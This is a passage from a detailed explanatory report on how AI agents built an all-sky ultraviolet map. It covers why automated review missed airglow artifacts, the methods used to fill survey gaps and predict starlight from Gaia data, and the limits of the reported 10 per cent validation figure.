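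Ménard's earlier work on GALEX's circular fields and their mismatched zero points probably also helped him recognise the circles, because he knew what kind of fault to expect. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that an experienced astronomer can spot faults AI review misses than that people in general can.

### Why the reviews may have missed it

赛博禅心 does not describe what the reviewing agents checked, so the reason they missed the circles is unknown. They may have relied on numbers that the circles barely affect, such as the map's average brightness, which stays correct if some fields are too bright and others equally too dark. A reviewer looking for larger errors would also have passed an error of 20 units in a sky of 300, which is 7 per cent.

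A different numerical test would have worked well. An agent could have compared the average brightness just inside the rim of each field with the average just outside it. Real structure in the sky would affect single fields, but it would average out over thousands of them because it doesn't line up with the edges of GALEX images. If the reviewers did rely on numbers, they chose the wrong test.

They may also have looked at pictures, but at the wrong scale. The all-sky image in 赛博禅心's article is 1,080 pixels wide, which makes a GALEX field less than 4 pixels across. A brightness scale chosen to show the Galactic plane could also make the darkest sky almost uniformly black. Ménard found the circles while looking at the faintest area in processed images.

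The reviewers may also have shared the assumptions of the agents that made the map. They may have used the same underlying model and read the same notes. If they read in the notes that an earlier step had subtracted the airglow, they might have accepted this and looked for problems elsewhere. A second round of review would then add little. If each reviewer had a 30 per cent chance of missing a given flaw, two independent reviewers would both miss it only 9 per cent of the time, but two who always missed the same flaws would both miss it 30 per cent of the time.

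The list of known problems may have made the remaining airglow easier to miss. Once the software included a step for subtracting airglow, an agent could reasonably have marked that item as done, even though having the step does not show how much airglow remains after it. This explanation fits the reported facts best, since Claude had named the problem in advance and the agents had removed part of the airglow.

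One missed flaw does not show how often such reviews fail. The two rounds may have caught other mistakes before Ménard saw the map, but 赛博禅心 does not report a number.

### The repair

Once Ménard had pointed out the circles, the agents found the cause and reprocessed the whole GALEX archive within hours. They evidently had the knowledge and tools to fix the problem and had only failed to notice it. Ménard's message also helped them find the cause, because he had already recognised that each circle was a single observation. The agents then had to work out which error changed from one observation to the next.

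The circles appeared only in dark regions, which suggested an offset rather than an error in the detector's sensitivity. Either airglow or zodiacal light can leave an offset, but zodiacal light does so only in the near ultraviolet, so circles in both bands would point to airglow.

赛博禅心 does not explain how Claude calculated the new corrections. One common approach uses the areas where neighbouring fields overlap. If the shared area measures 320 units in one field and 280 in the other, their offsets must differ by 40. A computer can then choose an offset for every field so that all the overlaps agree as closely as possible.

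With GALEX, this approach relies on overlaps near the rims of the images, where the detectors are least even. Trimming the fields to 1 degree would remove most of the shared area. Small errors can also build up from field to field. If each comparison is uncertain by 5 units, a chain of 100 fields could drift by about 5 × √100 = 50 units, too gradually to leave a visible edge.

Overlaps also cannot reveal an error that all the fields share. Adding 100 units to every image would leave the differences between them unchanged and produce no circles. *The Diffuse Ultraviolet Foreground* could not separate the steady part of the airglow from the real glow of the sky, and estimates that this leaves the zero level uncertain by 100 to 200 units. In a region of 300 units, that is a third to two-thirds of the brightness. Resolving this uncertainty would take spectra, which can distinguish the airglow's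 sharp oxygen lines from the smoother light of the Galaxy.

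## Predicting the diffuse glow where no data exist

The GALEX images miss a third of the sky, so the agents had to estimate the diffuse glow there from other kinds of light. According to *首张全天紫外线地图问世* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Claude Science worked out how ultraviolet brightness relates to visible, infrared and radio data where all of these exist. It then used that relation to fill in the missing third.

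### Why other wavelengths help

The dust that scatters ultraviolet starlight also absorbs some of it. The absorbed light warms the grains, which emit the energy as infrared light, much of it at wavelengths around 100 micrometres. Infrared telescopes have mapped the whole sky, including the Galactic plane, so astronomers know roughly where the dust is even where they have no ultraviolet images.

Radio maps help because the dust is mixed with hydrogen gas, whose atoms emit radio waves that pass through dust almost unhindered. Visible-light maps show the positions of many of the stars that illuminate the dust. IT之家 shows examples of visible, infrared and radio maps, from the Gaia and WISE satellites and the HI4PI radio survey, but does not say whether the model used these.

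The brightness of the glow depends on how much dust there is, how much ultraviolet light reaches it, and how much of the scattered light escapes towards Earth. Infrared and radio maps are a good guide to the amount of dust but a much poorer guide to the other two factors, which matter most near the Galactic plane.

### From infrared to ultraviolet

The simplest way to predict the glow is with a straight line. Murthy and colleagues compared GALEX's measurements with the sky's brightness at 100 micrometres, which astronomers give in megajanskys per steradian (MJy/sr). In photon units, they found

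far-ultraviolet glow = 302 × infrared brightness + 106

A patch with an infrared brightness of 2 MJy/sr should therefore have about 600 units of glow from its dust, or 710 with the constant added. For the near ultraviolet, the slope was 220 and the constant 193, which gives 633 units for the same patch. Infrared brightness accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the far ultraviolet (correlation 0.82) and half in the near ultraviolet (correlation 0.72).

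In a much dustier patch, at 50 MJy/sr, the slope alone predicts about 15,000 units. This is probably far too high, because Murthy and colleagues fitted the line only where the dust was thin, with an optical depth below 0.7. Dust with an optical depth of *τ* lets a fraction e^(−*τ*) of the light pass straight through, which is about half at a depth of 0.7. In thicker dust, the infrared brightness keeps rising because infrared light escapes easily, but the ultraviolet brightness levels off because little ultraviolet light escapes from the deeper layers.

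A formula used by Jo, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Construction of a far ultraviolet all sky map from an incomplete survey*, gives an idea of how much this matters. If the sources of light and the dust are evenly mixed in a flat layer, the fraction of the light that gets out is

(1 − e^(−*τ*)) / *τ*

Suppose the patch at 50 MJy/sr has an optical depth of 6. The fraction is then about 0.17, and the prediction drops from 15,000 units to about 2,500. Optical depth varies from cloud to cloud, but a prediction that leaves it out could easily be several times too bright.

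Hamden and colleagues found that the ultraviolet glow rises linearly with infrared brightness only up to about 8 MJy/sr, and with hydrogen only up to about 10²¹ atoms per square centimetre. In very thick dust there may be no useful relation. They cite a study of the Aquila region in which the glow correlated with the dust only where the dust was thin. Murthy and colleagues describe a similar problem in Ophiuchus and the Coalsack, where a thin cloud in front supplies most of the ultraviolet light and a massive cloud behind supplies most of the infrared.

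Even thin dust can be a poor guide to the ultraviolet glow if the lighting is unusual. Near Orion and the bright stars Spica and Achernar, Murthy and colleagues found ultraviolet-to-infrared ratios of about 1,000 photon units per MJy/sr, over three times the average. The earlier NUVIEWS survey found ratios of only 50 to 100. A patch at 2 MJy/sr could therefore have anything from 100 to 2,000 units of glow. Within the Draco cloud alone, the ratio varied by a factor of ten.

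Some of the glow, such as the constant 300 units in Hamden and colleagues' map, does not seem to follow the dust. *The Mystery of the Cosmic Diffuse Ultraviolet Background Radiation* (2014) describes a GALEX exposure of more than four hours, aimed at a known dust cloud. The cloud should have been visible in the image, but the glow was bright and almost perfectly uniform. The study attributes this glow to an unknown kind of emission from nearer gas or dust. A model can include such light by adding a constant, as the straight line does, but nobody knows whether the constant is the same in the Galactic plane.

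### The cosecant law

The cosecant law predicts the glow from Galactic latitude *b* alone, with brightness growing as 1/sin *b* towards the plane. With Murthy and colleagues' far-ultraviolet slope of 545, it gives 1,090 units at 30 degrees, about 6,250 at 5 degrees and about 31,000 at 1 degree. FIMS/SPEAR recorded values of only up to about 10,000 in the plane itself. The law exceeds that level within about 3 degrees of the plane, so it can't be used to fill the gap there.

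The ultraviolet cosecant law and the infrared relation are also inconsistent. Infrared brightness follows its own cosecant law with a slope of 2.6 MJy/sr, so dividing the ultraviolet slope of 545 by 2.6 should give the ratio of ultraviolet to infrared brightness. The result is 210, about a third lower than the 302 from the direct comparison, although Murthy and colleagues used the same GALEX data for the ultraviolet law and the comparison.

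The standard law fitted Hamden and colleagues' map poorly. They did much better above 20 degrees latitude with a version that accounts for the direction in which dust scatters light. Dust grains scatter most light close to its original direction. Dust far above the Galactic plane gets its light mainly from the stars below, so it scatters most of that light out of the Galaxy, away from Earth. Dust at low latitudes often lies between Earth and the stars, so more of its scattered light reaches Earth. The glow therefore decreases faster with latitude than the amount of dust does. The improved version doesn't cover the 20 degrees on either side of the plane, where most of the sky without data lies.

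Hamden and colleagues also found signs that GALEX's choice of fields had affected the data. They multiplied the glow in each pixel by sin *b*, which should remove the average trend with latitude. The resulting median was 451 units for GALEX, compared with 525 for FIMS/SPEAR, and they attributed the difference to bright regions that GALEX had skipped at all latitudes. A model trained on GALEX will therefore have few examples of dust near bright stars, and will tend to predict too little light there.

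### Learning the relation from examples

A model with more inputs can improve on both formulas. Neither news account gives the type of model Claude Science used, its exact inputs, or its training data. The closest published precedent is the map by Jo and colleagues, who filled the gaps in the FIMS/SPEAR survey with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights.

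The team first put all their maps on one grid, with pixels about a degree wide. Each pixel had five measurements at other wavelengths: the red light of ionised hydrogen, the amount by which dust reddens starlight, the amount of hydrogen gas, and the X-ray brightness in two bands. With the pixel's two sky coordinates, that made seven inputs. Because the measurements differed greatly in scale, the team took logarithms and adjusted every input to have the same average and spread.

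Of the 49,152 pixels in the grid, 37,152 also had a far-ultraviolet measurement. The team used 70 per cent of these for training. In each round, the network predicted a value for each pixel, and a program compared the predictions with the measurements and adjusted the network's weights slightly to reduce the average squared error. After 1,000 rounds, the team checked the network on the remaining 30 per cent. They then gave it the seven inputs for each of the 12,000 pixels without a measurement and used its outputs as the predicted part of the map.

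Unlike a straight-line fit, a network can learn that the ultraviolet levels off in thick dust. It can also use the red light of ionised hydrogen as a clue to where ultraviolet light is strong, because hot stars ionise the hydrogen around them. The coordinates let it learn that dust near Orion is unusually bright, even without information about Orion's stars.

Jo and colleagues trained their network on FIMS/SPEAR instead of GALEX because the GALEX data lacked the bright Galactic plane. The gaps in FIMS/SPEAR came mostly from satellite power problems unrelated to the sky's brightness, so the network could learn from measured pixels in the plane how to predict missing ones. When the team withheld a block of sky across the plane, the predictions differed from the measurements by 17.4 per cent on average. They presented the result as a reasonable map on a global scale, not a precise one.

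If Claude Science trained its model on GALEX alone, the model had far fewer examples of this kind. At 50 MJy/sr, it might roughly follow the straight line and predict 15,000 units, or it might level off near the brightest value it had seen. Both would fit the training data equally well. Even low-resolution FIMS/SPEAR readings from the plane would help show which prediction is better. The agents had those readings, but neither IT之家 nor 赛博禅心 reports whether they used them for training.

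GALEX's late near-ultraviolet images of the plane could have helped as well. Murthy and colleagues found that the two bands follow each other very closely, with a correlation of 0.97:

far-ultraviolet glow = 1.41 × near-ultraviolet glow − 158

A patch with 2,000 units in the near ultraviolet should have about 2,660 in the far ultraviolet. The far ultraviolet tracks the near ultraviolet much more closely than it tracks infrared light, because both ultraviolet bands show scattered starlight. But this relation comes from data that mostly exclude the galactic plane, where thick dust could change the ratio. Other sources, such as glowing molecular hydrogen, can also contribute 20 per cent or more of the far-ultraviolet signal. IT之家 does not list the near ultraviolet among the inputs.

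It is also hard to tell which inputs a network needs. As a test, Jo and colleagues added an eighth map, of variations in the Earth's gravity field, which had nothing to do with the ultraviolet sky. The predictions hardly changed, and their correlation with GALEX rose slightly, from 0.951 to 0.962. The team concluded that the network had largely ignored the irrelevant map. Because training starts from random weights, scores vary a little from run to run, so an improvement this small is not evidence that a new input has helped.

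### Why predicted areas look smooth

Jo and colleagues noticed that the predicted parts of their map were smoother than the measured parts. After correcting for latitude, the typical spread of values was a factor of about 1.7 either way in the measured sky and about 1.3 in the predicted sky. Some of the extra variation in the measurements is noise, but a network trained this way would produce smoother results even from perfect data.

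Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patches have identical infrared, radio and visible brightness, but one has 400 units of ultraviolet glow and the other has 1,000 because a hot star is nearby. The network has the same inputs for both, so it must give the same answer. The answer with the smallest average squared error is 700, which is wrong for each patch but right on average. If the network works with logarithms, as this one did, the best answer is the square root of 400 × 1,000, or about 632, which is also about 10 per cent too low on average.

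A smooth prediction can get the overall brightness of a region about right but miss its brightest and darkest spots. More training on the same inputs would not fix this, because the inputs don't contain the missing information.

### What inpainting adds

The two news accounts differ on how the gaps were filled. 赛博禅心 says Ménard had Claude use inpainting, and likens it to restoring a damaged photograph with a model trained on a huge number of pictures. IT之家 describes something closer to regression, a statistical method that predicts one quantity from others, as with the straight line used to predict ultraviolet from infrared.

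The simplest form of regression predicts the ultraviolet value at each pixel from the infrared, radio and visible values at that pixel alone. Inpainting also uses the surrounding pixels. A very simple version would fill a hole between areas of 400 and 600 units with values that rise gradually from one to the other. A more capable model learns what patterns usually look like, so it can continue a filament of dust across a hole.

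The methods work well together. A model can take in a patch of sky where the infrared and radio maps are complete but the ultraviolet map is missing a piece. It can use the other wavelengths to predict the brightness and shapes inside the hole, and the surrounding ultraviolet measurements to blend the edges. The agents may well have done something like this, which would make both accounts correct. 赛博禅心's remark about photographs probably explains the general idea of inpainting, since a model that had seen only ordinary photographs would have no basis for predicting a dust cloud's ultraviolet brightness.

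Nearby measurements help less as the gap gets larger. If GALEX skipped a single field because of one bright star, no point inside the gap is more than about 0.6 degrees from a measurement. In the middle of a gap 20 degrees wide, the nearest measurement is 10 degrees away. Dust clouds are much smaller than that, so measurements at the edges provide almost no information about the middle. In the large gaps along the Galactic plane, the prediction has to rely almost entirely on the other wavelengths.

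Inpainting can also create detail that no telescope recorded. If the model carries a filament over from the infrared map into the ultraviolet, the infrared data are evidence that the dust exists, even if its ultraviolet brightness is uncertain. But a model trained to produce realistic images may add filaments because the measured sky usually has them, and these could have the right size and contrast but be in the wrong place. Sharp detail in a predicted area therefore does not show that the prediction is accurate, and astronomers would need to compare it with the infrared map before trusting it. The predictions of Jo and colleagues are smoother, so they at least look less detailed than the real data.

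### Calculating the glow from stars and dust

Astronomers can also calculate the ultraviolet light from physics. They place the known stars in three dimensions, work out how much ultraviolet light each one emits, and calculate how much the dust along the way dims it. This has become much more practical because the Gaia satellite has measured the distances to many stars, which also lets astronomers map the dust in three dimensions.

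Lomeli, Silsbee and colleagues (2026), in *Map of the Interstellar Continuum FUV Field within 800 Parsecs*, made such a calculation for the space within about 2,600 light years of the Sun (a parsec is 3.26 light years). They added up the light of 862,262 hot stars. At any point in space, a star contributes in proportion to

(ultraviolet output / distance²) × e^(−*τ*)

where *τ* is the optical depth of the dust between the star and that point. The dust map came from the reddening of 54 million stars. At the Sun's position, the total agreed with earlier satellite measurements to within a few tens of per cent, although the model has no adjustable settings to bring it into line with them.

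This map cannot replace Ménard's, because it shows how much ultraviolet light passes through each place in space, while Ménard's shows how bright the sky looks in each direction from Earth. It also leaves out scattered light to save computing time. Lomeli and colleagues estimate that this omission typically causes an error of 10 to 15 per cent, rising to about 40 per cent in dense gas. That is acceptable for estimating how strongly a cloud is lit, but not for mapping the diffuse glow, which is mostly scattered light.

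Bish, Peek and colleagues (2026), in *LightCube*, do include scattering. Their program follows packets of light from 17,000 stars as dust absorbs them or sends them in new directions. The stars' brightnesses come mainly from TD-1, the satellite that surveyed the whole sky in the 1970s, and two of its bands lie close to those of Ménard's map. Half of the ultraviolet light in the model comes from only 158 very bright stars, and TD-1 measured many of those that GALEX had to avoid.

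LightCube also gives the light at each point in space. To turn such a model into a sky map, a program would have to add up the light that dust scatters towards Earth along each line of sight, allowing for the dust that this light meets on the way. Jo and colleagues used ten billion simulated photons to model the glow seen from Earth in a region more than 50 degrees across, around Orion and Taurus. Their simulation had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured pixels and 0.96 with those predicted by the neural network. The team suggests that the predicted pixels matched more closely because they contain less noise. In faint areas the simulation was about 300 units too dim, perhaps because it left out light from beyond the Galaxy or because the dust map was inaccurate.

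These calculations depend heavily on how dust scatters ultraviolet light, which astronomers have not settled. Jo and colleagues assumed that grains scatter 43 per cent of the far-ultraviolet light that hits them, while Hamden and colleagues got a best fit of 62 per cent. In thin dust the glow is proportional to this figure, so the higher value would make the glow 44 per cent brighter if nothing else changed. Murthy and colleagues tried similar models on their GALEX map but found too many mismatches in individual regions "to place much faith in the results".

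Small errors in distance can also have large effects. The star Omicron Persei lies near the edge of a dense cloud. When Bish and colleagues corrected its brightness for the dust that their map placed in front of it, the star appeared about five times as luminous as any other in the model. They judged this unphysical and used an older estimate of the dust instead. A similar error in a less conspicuous star might go unnoticed, and the clouds around it would glow too brightly in the finished map.

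Physical models have an advantage in the Galactic plane, where the learned relation is weakest. The dust there is so thick that ultraviolet light cannot travel far, so a model needs to include only the nearer stars. In a simplified calculation by Lomeli and colleagues, 99 per cent of the ultraviolet light reaching a point in the middle of the plane came from within 800 parsecs. At 300 parsecs above the plane, the figure was 76 per cent. Real dust is patchy and lets through more light from distant stars than in this calculation, but existing dust maps should still cover most of the region the light comes from.

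A physical model could predict a bright halo around a hot star in the Galactic plane that GALEX never observed, while a model learned from infrared and radio brightness might miss it. But the physical model's predictions would be less sharp than the infrared and radio maps. LightCube's cells are 2 parsecs wide, which at a distance of 300 parsecs spans about 0.4 degrees, a third of the width of a GALEX field. The learned model can follow much finer structure, and it can allow for light of unknown origin that a physical model leaves out.

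Astronomers could combine the two by giving a learned model the calculated strength of the starlight as an extra input, along with the infrared and radio maps. In the invented example above, this would let the model distinguish the patch of 400 units from the patch of 1,000. Neither news account mentions such an input in Ménard's map.

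## Predicting the light of more than 100 million stars

In the last step, according to 赛博禅心, Claude added more than 100 million stars to the filled-in background, estimating their ultraviolet brightness from visible-light measurements by Gaia, the European Space Agency's star-mapping satellite. That is more than the total number of sources catalogued in GALEX's widest survey, which was about 83 million, some of them galaxies.

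Stars are in some ways easier to predict than the glow. Gaia measured each star's position and visible brightness, even in the Galactic plane, so a model does not need to predict where the starlight comes from. Stars of the same temperature and composition also emit much the same light wherever they are, so a relation learned far from the plane should mostly hold inside it. But Gaia records only light between 330 and 1,050 nanometres, and both of the map's bands lie at shorter wavelengths.

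### From visible light to ultraviolet

赛博禅心 does not describe Claude's method, but any estimate of this kind has to go through similar steps. A star's colour indicates its temperature, because hotter stars are bluer. Gaia also took low-resolution spectra of many stars, which give a better temperature and some information about composition. The temperature determines how much ultraviolet light the star should emit for its visible brightness. The last step is to allow for extinction. Together,

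ultraviolet brightness = visible brightness × *R* × *D*

where *R* is the ratio of ultraviolet to visible light that the star emits, and *D* is the extra dimming by dust in the ultraviolet.

The dust cloud from the start of this account lets through 40 per cent of visible light and 9 per cent of ultraviolet, so for a star behind it, *D* is 0.09 / 0.40, or about 0.22. The simplest assumption for *R* is that the star is a black body, an ideal object whose light depends only on its temperature. At 6,000 kelvin (K), a black body emits 0.19 times as much light at 232 nanometres as at 550, and 0.008 times as much at 154. A 6,000 K star behind the cloud should therefore appear about 4 per cent as bright in the near ultraviolet as in visible light, and about 0.2 per cent as bright in the far ultraviolet.

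### How temperature errors grow

At a fixed wavelength, the brightness of each square metre of a black body is proportional to

1 / (e^*x* − 1), with *x* = 14,388,000 / (*λT*)

where *λ* is the wavelength in nanometres and *T* the temperature in kelvin. At 154 nanometres, *x* is 17.0 for a star at 5,500 K and 15.6 for one at 6,000 K. Because *x* is an exponent, this small drop makes the surface 4.1 times brighter. The same rise in temperature multiplies the brightness by 2.6 at 232 nanometres and by only 1.5 at 550.

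Some of this error cancels, because Gaia measured the visible brightness directly. If Claude mistook a 5,500 K star for a 6,000 K one, it would predict about 1.7 times too much light in the near ultraviolet and 2.8 times too much in the far ultraviolet.

Zhang and colleagues published a catalogue in 2023 that gives temperatures for 220 million stars from Gaia spectra, with a typical error of 90 K. For a star at 5,500 K, that error changes its predicted light by about 11 per cent in the near ultraviolet and 22 per cent in the far ultraviolet.

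The sensitivity falls as stars get hotter. The table shows how a black body's predicted brightness changes if the temperature estimate is 10 per cent too high and the visible brightness is correct.

| True temperature | Estimated temperature | Near ultraviolet too bright by a factor of | Far ultraviolet too bright by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 K | 6,050 K | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 K | 11,000 K | 1.4 | 1.8 |
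| 20,000 K | 22,000 K | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A hot star's temperature is also harder to measure in visible light than a cooler star's. For a black body at 5,500 K, a 10 per cent rise in temperature increases the ratio of light at 500 nanometres to light at 800 nanometres by 18 per cent. At 20,000 K, the increase is only 3 per cent, which a slight error in the assumed amount of dust can hide. A 10 per cent error in temperature is therefore much more likely for the hot star.

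The LightCube model suggests that a small number of hot stars produce most of the far-ultraviolet starlight, while most of the 100 million stars add very little. The number of stars in the layer is therefore a poor guide to how accurate its total brightness is.

### Learning the relation from real stars

Real stars differ from black bodies because the gas in their outer layers absorbs some wavelengths more than others. Astronomers can calculate the difference from models of stars or learn it from stars that both Gaia and GALEX observed. *Massive Acquisition of Ultraviolet Color Excess Information from GALEX and UVOT Bands* took the second approach to measure dust, but the same approach could also be used to predict ultraviolet brightness.

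The team sorted stars into groups by temperature, iron content and surface gravity, which separates giants from ordinary stars. They assumed that the bluest 5 per cent of each group in visible light were nearly free of dust, and calculated the median ultraviolet colour of those stars. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the results of many decision trees, to give the expected colour for any combination of the three properties. The difference between a star's expected and observed colours shows how much dust lies in front of it. To predict the ultraviolet colour of a star that GALEX never observed, one would start from the expected colour and add the effect of dust, estimated in some other way.

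Iron content affected the stars' ultraviolet colours much more than their visible ones. Stars with more iron and other heavy elements were redder, meaning they emitted less ultraviolet light for their visible brightness, an effect that a prediction based on temperature alone would miss.

The far-ultraviolet part of the relation is based on much less data. The team obtained results for 11,624,802 stars in the near ultraviolet but only 65,531 in the far ultraviolet, partly because far fewer stars are bright enough there. *Hot Stars in the GALEX Ultraviolet Sky Surveys* (2024) notes that GALEX detected only about 10 per cent of its near-ultraviolet sources in the far ultraviolet, largely because cool stars are so common. The team also included stars as cool as 4,500 K in the near ultraviolet, but only those hotter than 7,000 K in the far ultraviolet.

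Among the stars with temperatures from the Zhang catalogue, each group has on average about 80 stars in the near-ultraviolet sample but only about 22 in the far-ultraviolet sample, where the bluest 5 per cent of a group is roughly one star. Where a group's value looked anomalous, the team replaced it with an average of the values of neighbouring groups.

Most of the stars in Gaia's catalogue are cooler than 7,000 K, and this relation does not cover their far-ultraviolet light. For these stars, Claude would have had to extend a learned relation beyond its data or use a theoretical model, and the two methods can give noticeably different results. When the team compared their results for ordinary stars with a standard set of stellar models, the typical difference was close to zero in the near ultraviolet but about 35 per cent in the far ultraviolet. The models were also redder than the observations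 for the cooler stars, so they would predict too little ultraviolet light for them.

### Dust in front of the stars

Extinction probably causes the largest errors in the Galactic plane. The 2025 study puts ultraviolet extinction at about three times visible extinction, measured in magnitudes. Tripling the magnitudes means cubing the fraction of light that gets through, so dust that lets through 40 per cent of visible light lets through 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, of ultraviolet. The coefficients from Bianchi and colleagues give 9 per cent for the same dust. The difference is modest for thin dust but grows quickly, reaching a factor of about six when only 1 per cent of visible light gets through.

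A single rule for converting extinction from one wavelength range to another may not be right everywhere. Astronomers usually describe how extinction changes with wavelength by one number, which varies with the type of dust. The study mapped this number from ultraviolet and visible data and compared the result with earlier maps from visible and infrared data. In some regions the trends were opposite, and the team concluded that one number may not be enough to cover all three ranges. The team's ultraviolet extinction maps cover about two-thirds of the sky, because they need ultraviolet measurements. Over much of the Milky Way's plane, Claude would have had to convert visible or infrared extinction to ultraviolet without local measurements to check the conversion.

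Dust also distorts the temperature estimate because it reddens starlight, so a hot star behind dust can have the same colour as a cooler star with no dust in front of it. For example, dust that lets through about 30 per cent of visible light can make a black body at 10,000 K look roughly like one at 6,000 K. For the same visible brightness, the hotter star emits about 10 times as much near-ultraviolet light and 83 times as much far-ultraviolet light. The unnoticed dust reduces that excess by a factor of about 7 to 11, depending on which of the two rules applies. The errors from underestimating the temperature and ignoring the dust therefore almost cancel in the near ultraviolet, but the far-ultraviolet prediction would still be 7 to 12 times too faint.

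Zhang and colleagues reduced this confusion by adding infrared brightness, which dust affects much less. If Claude used their catalogue or a similar one, its temperature estimates for stars in the plane should be considerably better than estimates from colours alone.

### Companions and magnetic activity

Some stars have a source of ultraviolet light that barely shows in visible light. A white dwarf, the hot core left behind by a dead star, can orbit an ordinary star so closely that Gaia records the two as one. Suppose that the ordinary star is as large as the Sun and has a temperature of 5,500 K, and that the white dwarf is a hundredth as wide and has a temperature of 20,000 K. As black bodies, they compare as follows:

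| Wavelength | White dwarf's brightness relative to the ordinary star |
|---|---|
| 550 nanometres | 0.4 per cent |
| 232 nanometres | 37 per cent |
| 154 nanometres | about 22 times as bright |

The extra 0.4 per cent of visible light would be very hard to notice, but a prediction based on the ordinary star alone would miss more than 95 per cent of the pair's far-ultraviolet light.

Magnetic activity has a similar effect in single stars. It heats the chromosphere, a thin layer of gas above the star's surface, so the star emits more ultraviolet light than expected from its surface temperature. Young, fast-spinning stars tend to be the most active. Two stars with the same Gaia colours can therefore differ in the ultraviolet, especially the far ultraviolet, where a cool star's surface emits almost nothing. The 2025 team selected their dust-free stars in visible light partly because some stars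 might be active.

As with the diffuse glow, a model trained on enough GALEX stars could predict the stars' combined light about right, but it would predict most stars to be slightly too bright and the unusual ones much too faint.

### Where the predicted stars appear

The published accounts don't make clear whether Claude added predicted stars to the whole map or only to the gaps. 赛博禅心 says the stars were added on top of the filled-in background, which could mean either. The rule that GALEX measurements take priority over predictions suggests that Claude added them only to the gaps. GALEX's images already contain stars, so adding predicted stars to them would count the same light twice unless the agents had first removed the measured stars.

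The map's labels are slightly more informative, because Ménard applies them to pixels rather than to single stars. If 100 million stars were spread evenly over the sky, there would be about 2,400 per square degree, or 17 in every pixel 5 arcminutes wide. The map's pixel size may be different, and stars are much more crowded near the plane of the Milky Way. But if the layer covered the whole sky and its stars counted as predictions, most pixels of that size would be labeled "predicted", well over the reported third. So either the predicted stars are mainly in the gaps, or the labels describe only the background and some "measured" pixels contain predicted starlight. The first seems more likely.

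Double counting could also happen inside the gaps. GALEX could not separate the faintest stars from the background, so their light is part of the glow it measured. A model trained on that glow would predict some faint starlight along with the light scattered by dust. Adding those stars from Gaia would then make the gaps too bright, probably most in the plane, where faint stars are densest.

### Would newer Gaia data help?

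The star layer almost certainly uses Gaia's third data release (DR3). IT之家 shows a visible-light image from Anthropic's post that credits DR3, though the star layer could have come from a different release. The fourth release (DR4) came out on December 2, 2026, almost eight weeks after the map. Panyos (2026), in *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*, reports that DR4 draws on 66 months of observations and covers 2.8 billion stars and other objects.

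DR3 used 34 months of data. If temperature errors came only from random noise, 66 months of data would reduce them by a factor of √(66/34), or about 1.4. A typical error of 90 K would fall to about 65 K, and the resulting far-ultraviolet error for a star at 5,500 K would fall from 22 to about 16 per cent. The real improvement is probably smaller for bright stars, whose errors come largely from the models used to interpret their spectra.

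DR4 should help more with stars that previously had no published spectrum. *Gaia data release 3* lists about 220 million low-resolution spectra, while ESA's *Gaia DR4 content*, a guide to what the agency expected to release, lists 1.82 billion. The guide also lists tables of properties for 13 million hot stars and 42 million active stars or stars with bright emission lines, as well as orbits for 5.9 million pairs. Claude could use these to find some of the stars for which a simple conversion from visible to ultraviolet light fails.

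The brightest stars would still need separate treatment. DR4 has a special table for 49 of the 51 brightest stars in the sky, but it gives their positions, motions and distances, not their ultraviolet output. For many of these, TD-1's direct measurements would be better than any prediction from Gaia. For the rest, better Gaia spectra can improve the temperature estimates, but converting them to far-ultraviolet brightness would still depend on GALEX's much smaller sample.

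## The hidden-region test and what it says about the real gaps

To check the predicted glow, Ménard had Claude hide regions with ultraviolet measurements and predict their values from the remaining data. After several improvements, the estimates came within about 10 per cent of the real values, according to Schock (2026) in *UV-Himmel: Claude Science kartiert, was Ihr Auge nie sieht*, a German news item produced with AI tools. 赛博禅心 gives the same figure and adds that the eye can hardly see a difference.

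That is plausible for a map with a logarithmic brightness scale. With 256 shades between 200 and 10,000 photon units, a 10 per cent error changes a pixel by about 6 shades. A 50 per cent error would change it by about 27, roughly a tenth of the scale, and the picture would probably still be good enough for a lecture. Anyone who wants to use the numbers needs to know more about the test.

Neither account gives the number, size or location of the hidden regions, names the band, or explains how Ménard calculated the 10 per cent. The figure probably applies to the background alone, because 赛博禅心 mentions it before the step in which Claude added the stars. The predicted stars, some of which could be wrong by a factor of several, would need a separate test. Claude could hide some of the stars that GALEX measured and predict them from Gaia data.

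### What "within 10 per cent" could mean

The phrase might refer to the average error per pixel, a limit that most pixels stay below, or the error in each region's total brightness. If nine out of ten pixels are wrong by 2 per cent and the tenth by 82 per cent, the average error is 10 per cent, although no pixel's error is close to that. In a map of the glow, the bad pixel could well be the most interesting one, such as one showing a cloud beside a hot star.

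Models of this kind tend to smooth the sky, which makes bright spots too faint and dark spots too bright. A region's total can be exactly right despite these errors.

It also matters whether the errors cancel. If each pixel is 10 per cent too bright or too faint at random, the average over 100 pixels is typically wrong by only about 1 per cent, but if every pixel is 10 per cent too bright, the average is wrong by 10 per cent. The usual average error ignores the sign, so it is the same in both cases. An astronomer adding up the light of a large region could tolerate the random errors but not the consistent bias. Publishing the signed average error as well would distinguish the two.

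The meaning of the figure also depends on pixel size. In a short GALEX exposure of dark sky, random noise is about 36 units in a far-ultraviolet pixel 2 arcminutes wide. If the true glow there is 300 units, even a perfect prediction would differ from the measurement by nearly 10 per cent on average. Averaging over a square degree removes most of the noise, so a 10 per cent difference at that scale would be almost entirely the model's error, and a much less impressive result.

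The test also cannot reveal any steady airglow left in the GALEX data. A model trained on these data learns to predict that airglow too, and those predictions are scored as correct. For example, an error of 30 units is 10 per cent of a measured brightness of 300 units, but if 100 of those 300 units are airglow, the error is 15 per cent of the true glow.

### Refining against the same regions

Ménard and Claude reached 10 per cent after several refinements. If they used the same hidden regions each time, the final score may be slightly too good, because they could have kept changes that happened to suit those regions.

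Five versions of the model could all have a true error of 12 per cent and still get different test scores, because each happens to suit the hidden regions better or worse. If chance moves each score up or down by about 2 percentage points, the best of the five will score about 9.7 per cent on average. Someone who picks that version and reports its score will be claiming an improvement that did not happen.

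The usual remedy is to set aside a second group of regions and use it only once, after the last change. Choosing new regions for every round would also help. Neither account mentions either precaution. With many hidden regions, chance would affect the scores much less, and some of the refinements were probably real improvements. I expect this effect to amount to a few percentage points at most, far less than the effect of the regions' locations.

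### Why a hidden patch is easier than a real gap

Neighbouring parts of the sky tend to have similar brightness, because dust clouds and the starlight falling on them usually extend over many pixels. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation. Earth scientists encounter it whenever they make a continuous map from scattered measurements, and they have studied in detail how it affects accuracy tests.

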